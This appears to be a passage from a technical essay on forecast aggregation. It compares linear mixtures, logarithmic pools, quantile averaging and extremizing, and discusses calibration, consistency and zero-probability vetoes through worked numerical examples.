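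A related property concerns merging outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) states it as a requirement that pooling first and then computing an event's probability should give the same answer as computing each member's probability first and then pooling. The logarithmic pool fails this requirement. Divide the possible case counts into three ranges:

| | 110 or fewer | 110 to 120 | More than 120 |
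|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Forecaster B | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| Mixture | 43.2% | 30.7% | 26.1% |

Adding the mixture's last two columns gives 57%, the same as before. Applying the logarithmic pool to these three ranges gives a 72% chance of more than 110 cases. Merging the top two ranges first gives 74%, and using the full densities gives 83%. Someone using the logarithmic pool for a survey would therefore get an answer that depends on the choice of ranges.

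Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that only a linear rule can avoid this. The simplest version of the argument supposes that some function h turns the members' probabilities for any event into the group's probability. Take two events that cannot both happen, with probabilities a₁ and b₁ according to the first forecaster and a₂ and b₂ according to the second. The chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their chances, for each forecaster and for the group, so

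h(a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂) = h(a₁, a₂) + h(b₁, b₂).

A function that adds up like this and stays between 0 and 1 must have the form w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, with nonnegative weights. An event that both forecasters consider certain must also be certain for the group, so the weights sum to 1 and the function is a mixture.

The argument requires at least three possible outcomes, which are the two events and whatever else might happen. If the only outcomes are yes and no, h only has to give them probabilities that sum to 1, and many other formulas do that too.

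The function could also differ from event to event, for example between "more than 110 cases" and "a vaccine arrives by June". Koliander and colleagues show that this weaker requirement permits only one addition to the mixture, a distribution that stays the same, with the same weight, whatever the forecasters report. It might represent the opinion of the person combining the forecasts. Requiring the group to accept whatever the forecasters unanimously report rules out this addition.

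### Whether consistency is worth demanding

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that consistency wastes information. In their example, Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and asks two professors. To screen out eccentrics, he also asks each whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first professor gives New Jersey 85% and is certain that Nixon is human. The second gives New Jersey 90% and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Mr X should now ignore the second professor, but if he had asked only about residence, equal weights would have been justified. A rule with fixed weights has to use the same weights in both cases.

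The example is a good argument against fixing the weights before reading the forecasts, but a weaker one against mixtures, because Mr X can read everything, set the weights to 1 and 0, and then merge outcomes as he likes.

Kyburg and Pittarelli's other, more serious complaint is that a mixture can make two events dependent even when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose one forecaster thinks a coin lands heads 10% of the time, another thinks 50%, and both consider the tosses independent. Their equal mixture gives heads a 30% chance on each toss and two heads in a row a 13% chance, whereas independence would imply 9%. After one head, the mixture's chance of another rises from 30% to 43%.

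If one of the forecasters is right, this is correct reasoning, because a head is evidence for the one who expected more heads. Kyburg and Pittarelli's own betting example supports that reading, though they use it to criticise mixtures. They imagine an opponent who bets against someone using these mixed odds, selling a ticket that pays $100 on two heads for $13 and buying one that pays $150 on a head followed by a tail for $25.50. If heads has probability p, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

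−250p² + 150p − 12.5.

The profit is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and peaks at $10 at p = 0.3. Someone who offers the mixed odds therefore loses nothing on these bets if either forecaster is right, but loses money if the true probability is between their two forecasts.

Dietrich and List (2013) question consistency for another reason. Some events are basic and others derive from them, and they suggest pooling opinions about the basic events first. Suppose an outbreak requires both an imported case and waning immunity, which are independent. One forecaster gives these probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%. Each puts the chance of an outbreak at 9%, so the mixture does too. Averaging their probabilities for the basic events first gives 50% for each, and therefore 25% for the outbreak. The mixture is right if one forecaster is right about both events, but 25% is more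 sensible if each might be right about one and wrong about the other.

Consistency is therefore most valuable in a published forecast that many people will consult about different events, since their answers should fit together. It is less persuasive as a rule for forming the best possible opinion. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, describes the requirements that theorists place on pooling rules as "more of an extensive wish list than a coherent set of desiderata". Consistency seems to belong on such a wish list, since it is useful but can be given up for something better.

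### Why a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two different calibrated forecasts always produces an uncalibrated one. Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to any number of forecasters and showed that the mixture is underconfident. Their proof uses Z, the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the one that occurred. If 110 cases occur, Z is 0.84 for A and 0.02 for B.

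1. Record a forecaster's Z every month. If the forecaster is calibrated, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because outcomes fall below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, below the 10% quantile 10% of the time, and so on. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12.
2. If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails, Z is often near 0 or 1, and its variance exceeds 1/12. If they are too wide, Z clusters around the middle and its variance is below 1/12.
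3. The mixture averages cumulative probabilities at every value, including the one that occurs. Its own Z is therefore w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂.
4. The variance of a weighted average is the average of the variances minus a term for the differences. For two calibrated forecasters this gives

variance of Z = 1/12 − w₁w₂ · variance of (Z₁ − Z₂).

5. The last term is zero only if Z₁ − Z₂ never changes. Both numbers average 1/2, so the two forecasters would have to give the same cumulative probability to every outcome. Forecasters with different distributions do not do this, so the variance is below 1/12 and the mixture is too wide.

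The proof does not depend on normal distributions, on equal weights or on the forecasters' errors being independent.

A simplified version of an example from Knüppel and Krüger shows the size of the effect. Let the outcome be the sum of three independent parts, X₁ + X₂ + U, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first forecaster sees only X₁ and correctly reports a normal distribution with mean X₁ and variance 2. The second does the same with X₂. Their equal mixture has mean (X₁ + X₂)/2, which differs from the outcome by (X₁ + X₂)/2 + U, with variance 1.5. But the mixture's variance is 2 + (X₁ − X₂)²/4, which averages 2.5, so its 90% intervals contain about 96% of outcomes.

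The extra width also doesn't track the accuracy of the mixture's mean. If X₁ = 3 and X₂ = −1, the mixture has mean 1 and variance 6. If both are 1, it has mean 1 and variance 2. Someone who knew both numbers would give the outcome a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in either case, so the mixture's mean is equally accurate in both. Knüppel and Krüger prove that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the combined mean if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased and the weights minimise that error. They regard joint normality as a strict assumption.

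### Measuring the excess by disagreement

In the example, the average disagreement is 0.5 and the mixture's variance is too large by twice that, or 1. Knüppel and Krüger show that the excess is always twice the average disagreement when each forecaster's stated variance matches that forecaster's squared error on average. Disagreement counts twice because it raises the mixture's variance from 2 to 2.5 and also lowers the variance the mixture should have from 2 to 1.5. The correct variance is lower because the forecasters' separate mistakes partly cancel, which reduces the squared error.

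Krüger's 2026 paper extends the result from variances to whole distributions. It covers the kernel scores, a family of penalties that includes squared error, the CRPS and the Brier score, which is the usual penalty for yes-or-no forecasts. Each is built from a measure of distance between outcomes. For the CRPS this is the ordinary distance between two numbers, and the disagreement between two forecasts is

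d = ∫ (F₁(x) − F₂(x))² dx.

Unlike the variance of the means, d also reflects differences in spread and shape. A mixture's total disagreement D is the sum of wᵢwⱼd over all pairs of forecasters. For A and B, d is 11.9 cases and D is a quarter of that, about 3.0.

Krüger then proves an exact relationship that holds for every possible outcome:

score of the mixture = average score of the members − D.

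If 110 cases occur, A's penalty is 6.0 and B's is 7.3, an average of 6.6. The mixture's penalty is 3.7, an improvement of 3.0. If 120 cases occur, A's penalty is 14.5, B's is 1.2, and the mixture's is 4.9. The improvement is again 3.0, although B alone does better. A mixture is guaranteed only to beat its members' average penalty, so it may still lose to the best member or to another combining rule. With 110 cases, the quantile average's penalty would be 1.8.

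D also raises the mixture's expected penalty, which is the average penalty it would receive if its own forecast were right. A expects a penalty of 5.6 if A's forecast is right, and B expects 2.8 if B's is, so the mixture's expected penalty is their average plus D, or 4.2 + 3.0 = 7.2. If the forecasters' average penalties match their expectations, the mixture's expected penalty is above the members' average by D, while the penalty it actually receives is below that average by D. The difference between the mixture's expected and actual penalties is therefore twice the expected disagreement, as it was for variances. Krüger finds that quantile averages of such forecasters are also underconfident under mild conditions, but have a smaller expected penalty than the mixture.

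In Krüger's own data, mixtures of ten simple forecasts of exchange rates against the US dollar were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. The inflation mixtures showed no significant miscalibration. These tests do not separate the width added by mixing from any excess width already in the individual forecasts.

### When the forecasters are overconfident

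All these results assume that the individual forecasts have the right width. Gneiting and Ranjan acknowledge that forecasts are rarely ideal in practice and that the individual forecasts in real mixtures are often too narrow. They suggest that this helps explain why mixtures have worked so well.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, suppose each forecaster reports a variance of 1 when it should be 2. The mixture's variance then averages 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which equals its mean squared error. In general, a mixture has the right variance on average if its members' stated variances fall short of their squared errors by twice the expected disagreement. The mixture is too wide if the shortfall is smaller than that and too narrow if it is larger.

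Disagreement can reveal overconfidence. If two forecasters state their errors correctly, the root-mean-square gap between their means cannot exceed the sum of their standard deviations. For A and B that sum is 15 cases, and their means are 20 apart. One such month is weak evidence, but if the gap were usually this large, at least one of them would have to be biased or overconfident, and a mixture's extra width would be useful.

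However, mixing corrects overconfidence only by luck, because the added width depends on how much the forecasters disagree, not on how overconfident they are. If ten forecasters rely on the same faulty data, their distributions may agree closely and all be far too narrow, and mixing them will barely help. If all the distributions are too wide, no choice of weights can make the mixture narrow enough. Gneiting and Ranjan prove this using an outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, and forecasts with the same mean but variances of 2, 3 and upwards.

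Knüppel and Krüger think forecasts from statistical models are especially likely to have roughly the right variance, because fitting a model to past data tends to match its stated variance to its errors. The objection to mixtures is therefore stronger for well-fitted models than for people known to be overconfident.

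## Averaging quantiles: one distribution in the middle

A mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, partly because the distance between the forecasters' centres adds to its width. A quantile average leaves that distance out, which is either a correction or a mistake depending on why the forecasters disagree.

### Averaging a table of percentiles

Experts often state only three percentiles of their distributions. Suppose three epidemiologists give these for next month's cases:

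| | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Expert 2 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Expert 3 | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| Quantile average | 80 | 110 | 170 |

Each number in the last row is the average of the three above it. The combined 90% interval is 90 cases wide, the average width of the experts' intervals (90, 40 and 140).

To compute a mixture, an analyst would first have to fill in the rest of each distribution, such as how much probability expert 2 puts below 70. Cooke describes two common ways to do this, which are to fit a standard distribution to each expert's percentiles or to choose the least informative distribution that matches them over some background range. Three percentiles leave much more to the analyst's judgement than many do, and with many the details may hardly matter. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts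 of Probability Distributions*, used forecasts of Covid deaths at 23 probability levels. They joined the reported values with straight lines and tried two rules for where each distribution should end, which gave very similar results.

This convenience probably explains much of the method's popularity. Cooke knows of no guidance that recommends averaging percentiles, but says people often do it to summarise expert answers without adding assumptions. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began by averaging its teams' quantiles at each level and switched to the median in July 2020. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that simple methods of this type have won several forecasting competitions.

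Averaging percentiles requires no fitted distribution, but it assumes that the experts' 5th percentiles, for example, are all estimates of one number, the correct 5th percentile. That makes sense if the experts differ by small errors, but not if they hold rival theories.

### The same mean and a smaller variance

A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles F⁻¹(θ) over all probability levels θ between 0 and 1, because the quantile at a uniformly random level is a random draw from the distribution. Each combined quantile is a weighted average of the forecasters' quantiles at the same level, so the combined mean is the weighted average of their means. A mixture with the same weights has the same mean.

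The variances differ. At a given level, a draw from the mixture is one forecaster's quantile, chosen at random, while a draw from the quantile average is the average of them all. Let m be the shared mean. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

(Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(θ) − m)² ≤ Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(θ) − m)².

When we average over all levels, the left side becomes the variance of the quantile average and the right side becomes the variance of the mixture. The argument also works for all higher even powers.

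Cooke places the forecasters' average variance between the two:

variance of the mixture = average variance + variance of the means ≥ average variance ≥ variance of the quantile average.

For forecasters A and B, the three variances are 162.5, 62.5 and 56.25. The drop from 162.5 to 62.5 comes from ignoring the disagreement between their means. The further drop to 56.25 comes from averaging their standard deviations, 10 and 5, instead of their variances. Differences in shape can reduce the variance further. In Cooke's example, averaging the quantiles of a uniform distribution and a heavily skewed one of equal variance gives a distribution with 17% less variance than either.

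### Keeping the forecasters' shape

Distributions belong to the same location-scale family if shifting and stretching can turn any one of them into any other. The normal distributions form such a family. If forecaster i's quantiles are mᵢ + sᵢq(θ), where q is the family's standard quantile curve, their weighted average is

Σ wᵢmᵢ + (Σ wᵢsᵢ) · q(θ).

If the forecasters' distributions belong to the same location-scale family, averaging their quantiles gives another member of that family, with the averaged location and scale. Fakoor and colleagues credit Thomas and Ross (1980) with proving that quantile averaging preserves no other kind of family. Genest proved that any other formula that computes each combined quantile from the forecasters' quantiles at the same level will sometimes change the shape.

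Fakoor and colleagues point out that preserving the shape is good if the quantity really is normally distributed, but bad if each forecaster chose a normal distribution only for convenience, because the combination then inherits a shape that nobody had evidence for. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) applies quantile averaging to groups of similar neural networks. Such networks often differ only because their training started from different random settings. These differences are close to pure noise, so averaging their forecasts' locations and scales is reasonable.

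The averaged distribution also depends on the scale of measurement. If two forecasters' medians are 100 and 10,000 cases, the averaged median is 5,050. If the analyst averages the logarithms of their quantiles and converts back, it is 1,000. A mixture is the same on either scale. Logarithms are therefore worth considering when averaging the quantiles of forecasters who differ by large factors.

### A harmonic mean of densities

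Quantiles lie close together where a density is high. To take in a small extra probability dθ, one has to move a distance of dθ/f along the axis, where f is the density at that point. The quantile average moves by the average of the forecasters' distances, so for two equally weighted forecasters

1/f(x) = ½ · (1/f₁(x₁) + 1/f₂(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are their quantiles at the same level and x is the average of the two. The combined density is thus the harmonic mean of their densities at matching quantiles. At the medians, A's density is 0.040 and B's is 0.080, so the quantile average has a density of 0.053 at 110 cases.

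When forecasts are combined by averaging quantiles, the combined density at each quantile is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at that quantile. Cooke uses this identity to explain why quantile averages are so concentrated, with thinner tails than a mixture. He stresses that a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, for example, while their ordinary average is 0.5. But the identity does not show that the combined forecast is too narrow. If two forecasts have the same shape and spread, their densities at matching quantiles are equal, so the combined forecast is as wide as each of them.

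Cooke also suggests that a larger panel is more likely to include a very confident expert who shrinks the combined interval. That effect is limited, because if nine experts give equally wide intervals and a tenth gives a single value, the average width falls by only 10%. The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive to such an expert, since one normal forecast with almost no spread leaves the pool with almost no spread.

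### Ignoring the distance between forecasters

Adding 100 to every quantile of one forecaster adds 50 to every quantile of an equally weighted average of two. The combined distribution moves but does not widen. Suppose two forecasters give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 5, and their means are either 1 or 100 apart:

| | Means of 100 and 101 | Means of 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
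| Quantile average, standard deviation | 5 | 5 |
| Quantile average, 90% interval | 92.3 to 108.7 | 141.8 to 158.2 |
| Mixture, standard deviation | 5.02 | 50.2 |
| Mixture, 90% interval | 92.2 to 108.8 | 93.6 to 206.4 |

When the forecasters' means are 1 apart, the choice of rule makes almost no difference. When they are 100 apart, the quantile average puts 90% of its probability in a range that each forecaster gives less than one chance in a million billion. The logarithmic pool gives the same results as the quantile average here because the forecasters' standard deviations are equal.

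### The case for the sharper forecast

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, makes the main theoretical case for quantile averaging. The mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide, and the quantile average has the same mean with less spread. According to Taylor and Meng, Lichtendahl and colleagues value the shared mean because people often use the mean as a point forecast, and averaging point forecasts tends to work well. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that the quantile average gives narrower intervals around the median than the mixture does when the forecasts have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same spread, and their means lie symmetrically around the centre.

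They also argue that the quantile average can have a better shape, even when the mixture is already overconfident. Taylor and Meng give an example with two normal forecasts centred at -0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mixture has two peaks with a dip at 0. The quantile average has a single peak at 0, where its density is about three times the mixture's. If the forecasters differ by random errors around the truth, outcomes near 0 are the most likely, and the mixture gives them too little probability. In a 2017 study by Busetti, cited by Wang and colleagues, quantile averaging beat both the mixture and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases, which fits this reasoning. Tests by Lichtendahl and colleagues on economic surveys also favoured quantile averaging. If the forecasters hold rival theories, however, the combined distribution should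 have a dip near 0.

Fakoor and colleagues note that sharpness is desirable only if it does not worsen calibration, so the argument from sharpness depends on the individual forecasts having roughly the right width. But such forecasts usually cannot be far apart. If two unbiased forecasters correctly state standard deviations of 5, the root-mean-square gap between their means is at most 10, and the variance of their mixture averages at most 50. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 5 for the quantile average. A gap of 100 between their means would be strong evidence that at least one of them is badly wrong, in which case the argument no longer applies.

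The gain in accuracy can be small too. Krüger simulated three equally good, calibrated forecasters who each knew a different part of the outcome. The mean CRPS was 0.95 for their quantile average and 0.96 for their mixture. Someone who knew all three parts would have scored 0.68, so sharing information would have helped far more than switching from the mixture to the quantile average.

### Calibration is lost here too

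*A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) describes quantile averaging as a possible way to combine calibrated forecasts without losing calibration. But Krüger proves that, under mild conditions, a quantile average of strictly calibrated forecasts is not strictly calibrated. Strict calibration means that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

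The CRPS shows which way it errs. The penalty that a forecaster expects can be written as

∫ (2θ − 1) · F⁻¹(θ) dθ, taken over all levels from 0 to 1.

Since this formula only adds up multiples of quantiles, averaging the quantiles also averages the expected penalties. A's expected penalty is 5.6 and B's is 2.8, so the quantile average's is 4.2. Taylor and Meng prove that its actual penalty can't exceed the average of the forecasters' actual penalties. It is usually lower because the forecasters' errors partly cancel. If the forecasters' actual penalties match their expected ones, the quantile average is therefore underconfident, because its actual penalty is lower than its expected penalty.

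In Krüger's simulation setting, the three-way quantile average has an average variance of 3.5, but its mean has an average squared error of 2.8. The mixture's mean has the same average squared error, and the mixture's average variance is 4.2. Quantile averaging therefore halves the amount by which the variance exceeds the squared error, from 1.4 to 0.7.

In practice, quantile averages can be too narrow or too wide. *CALQA* (2026), a paper on checking combined forecasts, cites one study reporting that they can be overconfident and another in which averaging interval endpoints from the M4 forecasting competition produced intervals that were mostly too wide.

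### The charge of false confidence

Cooke's main objection to quantile averaging is that it can make a divided panel look certain. In an extreme case, one expert says a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and another says the same of 90 to 100. Their quantile average is uniform between 45 and 55, so all its probability is on values that both experts rule out.

If one of the two experts is right, this combination is certain to fail. The objection therefore succeeds when the forecasters hold rival hypotheses.

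This objection is partly right even when the forecasters differ only by noise, because two forecasters are too few for their errors to cancel. If noise separates the forecasters centred on 100 and 200, their midpoint of 150 may be a reasonable centre. But the size of the gap shows that their errors are large, so the standard deviation around 150 should be about 50, as in the mixture, instead of 5.

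Cooke's case is even stronger when experts are overconfident. If every expert's interval is too narrow, an interval of average width usually will be too, unless its centre is much more accurate than the individual ones. In Cooke's comparison of 49 expert studies, quantile averages were overconfident far more often than equal mixtures. But those studies used panels of human experts, so the result may not apply to statistical models fitted to past errors.

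Past forecasts can help show which combination suits a panel. Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that quantile averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are too wide, and that the mixture is useful when they are too narrow. Assuming that the forecasts share a symmetric shape and an equal scale, Taylor and Meng suggest computing both combinations for past periods. They recommend the quantile average if both combinations were too wide, and the mixture if both were too narrow. If the mixture was too wide and the quantile average too narrow, they recommend angular averaging, which averages the cumulative curves along sloping lines and produces a spread between those of the other two methods.

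### Several quantities and yes-or-no events

Quantile averaging relies on putting outcomes in order, which is easy for case counts but not for pairs of cases and hospital admissions. A month with many cases and few admissions is neither above nor below one with few cases and many admissions, so the pairs have no natural 5th percentile. An analyst can average the quantiles of each quantity separately, but that does not determine how cases and admissions vary together. Mathematicians have extended quantile averaging to such pairs by matching whole distributions in the way that moves probability as little as possible overall. The result depends on how much weight the analyst gives one extra case relative to one extra admission.

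The outcomes of a yes-or-no event can be ordered, but there is no outcome between them, so averaging quantiles can give probability to a value that can't occur. Suppose "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, and one forecaster gives the event a probability of 30% and another gives it 70%. The first forecaster's quantile is 0 up to the 70% level and 1 above it. The second forecaster's quantile jumps from 0 to 1 at the 30% level. Between those levels one quantile is 0 and the other is 1, so the average is ½. The combined distribution gives a 30% chance to "no", a 30% chance to "yes" and a 40% chance to ½.

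## Yes-or-no events: averaging probabilities or log odds

When the question is whether an event will happen, each forecast is a single probability. Since quantile averaging does not work for such questions, the choice is between the mixture and the logarithmic pool. The mixture is simply the mean of the forecasters' probabilities. To compute the logarithmic pool, convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer:

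ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

For this reason people often call the rule "averaging log odds".

### Two cases

Suppose one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, 1:99 and 1:9, which is about 1:30, or a probability of 3.2%.

The rules differ much more when nine forecasters give 0.1% and a tenth gives 50%. The mean is 5.1% and the pool is 0.2%. Small changes to these forecasts show which of them drives each result:

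| Forecasts | Mean probability | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 50% | 5.1% | 0.20% |
| Nine of 0.01%, one of 50% | 5.0% | 0.025% |
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 5% | 0.59% | 0.15% |

The mean probability depends almost entirely on the dissenter's forecast. If the other nine forecasters cut their probabilities to a tenth of their previous values, the mean hardly changes, while the probability obtained by averaging log odds falls by a factor of eight. For forecasts between about 10% and 90%, the choice between the two methods rarely matters much.

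When all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, averaging their log odds gives a probability at least as far from 50% as averaging the probabilities does. Averaging log odds therefore tends to produce more extreme forecasts, which makes it harder to tell from the evidence which rule is more accurate.

### The case for averaging probabilities

In the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen defends the mean with the example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. If one expert is well calibrated and has used all the available information, the other's number adds nothing, and we can't tell which expert is which, then the law of total probability gives 5.5%. The same reasoning supports a mixture of rival hypotheses.

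The weak point is the assumption that the forecasts can't help identify the good expert. A reader of Mennen's post simulated experts who all follow the same stream of news about an event but stop at different random times. Each expert is calibrated, but those who stop later know more, and their probabilities are usually closer to 0 or 1. Averaging log odds gives forecasts near 0 or 1 more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings in the simulations.

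Mennen points out that extreme probabilities do not always come from better information. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, even though 10% is less extreme. A probability suggests knowledge only when it is far from what a reasonable person would have believed beforehand.

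Mennen also argues that probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds separately gives 32.5% for each event, which totals only 97.4%. Pooling the whole distributions and rescaling gives one third each, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C. The logarithmic pool showed the same inconsistency with ranges of case counts, and it matters little when the forecast concerns a single event.

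Mennen also argues that probability is the right scale for decisions, because expected gains and losses are proportional to it. Suppose a flood would cost a town $1 million and a $20,000 barrier would prevent the damage. Nine engineers put the chance of a flood at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The expected loss is about $51,000 using the mean and $2,000 using the pool, so only the mean justifies the barrier. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth engineer alone has understood the problem, the town should build the barrier. But we can't determine which probability is right from the fact that expected loss is proportional to it.

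A commenter on the post gives a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent buy. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. Another commenter responds with an example in which ten people estimate the chance that a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them say one in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus and says one in ten. The ten probabilities are the same in both examples, even though the tenth person is foolish in the lottery example and is the only one worth listening to in the virus example.

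In the argument from betting, a single person would bet on an event at odds implying 1% and against it at odds implying 10%, but would refuse bets in between. Mennen suggests that such gaps exist because anyone willing to take the other side may know something that the person doesn't. The person's probability now should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning what the opponent knows, weighted by how likely each is. If 1% and 10% are equally likely, that average is 5.5%. The reasoning is sound, but the equal weights are an assumption. If 1% were twice as likely as 10%, the average would be 4%.

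### The case for averaging log odds

The main argument for averaging log odds comes from Bayes's theorem, which says that evidence multiplies the odds by a factor and so adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Going from 10% to 1% takes about as much evidence as going from 1% to 0.1%, even though the first change in probability is ten times as large. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* accordingly interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

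Averaging log odds makes sense when the experts have all studied the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by a random amount. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two experts miss by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, reporting 81% and 98.8%. Averaging their log odds recovers 95%, while averaging their probabilities gives 90%. If the experts have separate evidence, the group should add it instead of averaging it, and both methods give forecasts that are not extreme enough. If one expert relies on a mistaken theory, the supposed evidence in that forecast is worthless and should be left out of the average.

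The argument also assumes that extreme forecasts rest on strong evidence. That may be true of careful forecasters with good records. But an engineer may report a failure probability of one in a trillion because a calculation produced it, although the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far higher. Mennen objects that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a single unreliable forecaster can move the average log odds by any amount. By contrast, one forecaster in ten can move the mean probability by at most ten percentage points.

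Some supporters care more about how the rule handles new evidence. In a 2012 review of pooling methods for the geosciences, Denis Allard and colleagues preferred the logarithmic pool mainly for that reason. It also did better in their simulations.

As with whole distributions, the better choice depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### A forecast of zero

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 also gives it odds of 0, which makes the geometric mean of the odds 0 unless another forecaster reports 100%. Reducing the first forecaster's weight does not help, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. A forecast of 100% forces the pool to 100% in the same way, and if one forecaster reports 0 and another reports 100%, the pool is undefined.

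The veto also applies to parts of a density. If one forecaster considers every number of cases from 0 to 100 equally likely, and another does the same for 80 to 200, their logarithmic pool is spread evenly between 80 and 100, because it excludes any number that either forecaster considers impossible. The mixture keeps the whole range from 0 to 200.

It is sometimes right to let one forecast of 0 override all the others. If nine forecasters give an event 50% and the tenth has already seen that it didn't happen, the correct answer is 0, but the mean is 45%. Many zeros, however, are accidental. A survey respondent may leave a range blank because its probability seemed negligible. A computer model run 1,000 times will probably never produce an outcome with a true chance of one in 5,000.

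Theorists often avoid the problem through their definitions. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* excludes forecasts of 0 and 1 when it uses the logarithmic score, because pooling them would mean adding positive and negative infinity. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of language-model forecasters, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set the combined forecast to 0 if any forecaster reports 0, unless another reports 1, in which case they set it to 50%. This rule gives the undefined case a value but otherwise leaves the veto in place.

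Analysts can replace every 0 with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. With nine forecasts of 50% and one of 0, replacing the 0 with 1% gives a combined forecast of 39%, 0.01% gives 28%, and one in a million gives 20%. For densities, the equivalent is to blend each forecast with a small share of a very broad distribution before multiplying. If the forecaster is available, it is better to ask whether the 0 meant "impossible" or "very unlikely".

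The mean has the opposite weakness. If one forecaster in ten reports 50%, the mean cannot fall below 5%, however strong the other nine forecasters' evidence that the event will not happen.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the combined odds to a power d:

combined odds = (geometric mean of the odds)ᵈ.

Raising the combined odds to the power d is the same as multiplying the average log odds by d. A power of 1 changes nothing, and a power below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%. With d = 1.73, a combined forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92% and 95% becomes 99.4%. The same transformation can be applied to the mean probability.

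Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why this might help in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Their first reason is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. If the right forecast is 95%, a random error can lower someone's forecast by 20 points but raise it by no more than five, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. This pull does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds.

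The second reason is private information, which affects all three because forecasters who have seen only part of the evidence stay closer to 50%. In an example from Mennen's post, an event starts at 50%, and two experts with independent evidence each lower it to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3:1 against the event, which makes 9:1 together, so the group should be at 10%, which is the result of using a power of 2. With n forecasters, a starting point of 50% and fully independent evidence, the right power is n. If they have all seen the same evidence and judged it correctly, the right power is 1.

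Satopää and colleagues built their model of differing information partly to explain extremizing. In the model, the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. This fits a pattern reported in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). Average forecasts from teams of superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records, often needed little or no extremizing, and groups who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less. Members of such groups probably each have more of the relevant information, so what they know overlaps more.

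A different starting point changes the direction of the correction. If the event in Mennen's example had started at 10% and both experts had raised it to 25%, the group should be at 50%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead push it below 25%. A better formula measures distance from a baseline:

combined log odds = L₀ + d · (average log odds − L₀),

where L₀ is the log odds of the baseline probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, a power of 1.73 gives 0.3% with a baseline of 50% and 2.4% with a baseline of 5%. The first result is lower than either expert's forecast, merely because the event was unlikely to begin with.

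To fit the power d, an analyst needs past questions with known answers. The analyst computes the combined forecasts for many values of d and keeps the value that gives the lowest average penalty or makes the observed outcomes most probable. The best value for past questions will nearly always differ from 1, even if only by chance, so the analyst needs to check the fitted value on questions not used in the fitting.

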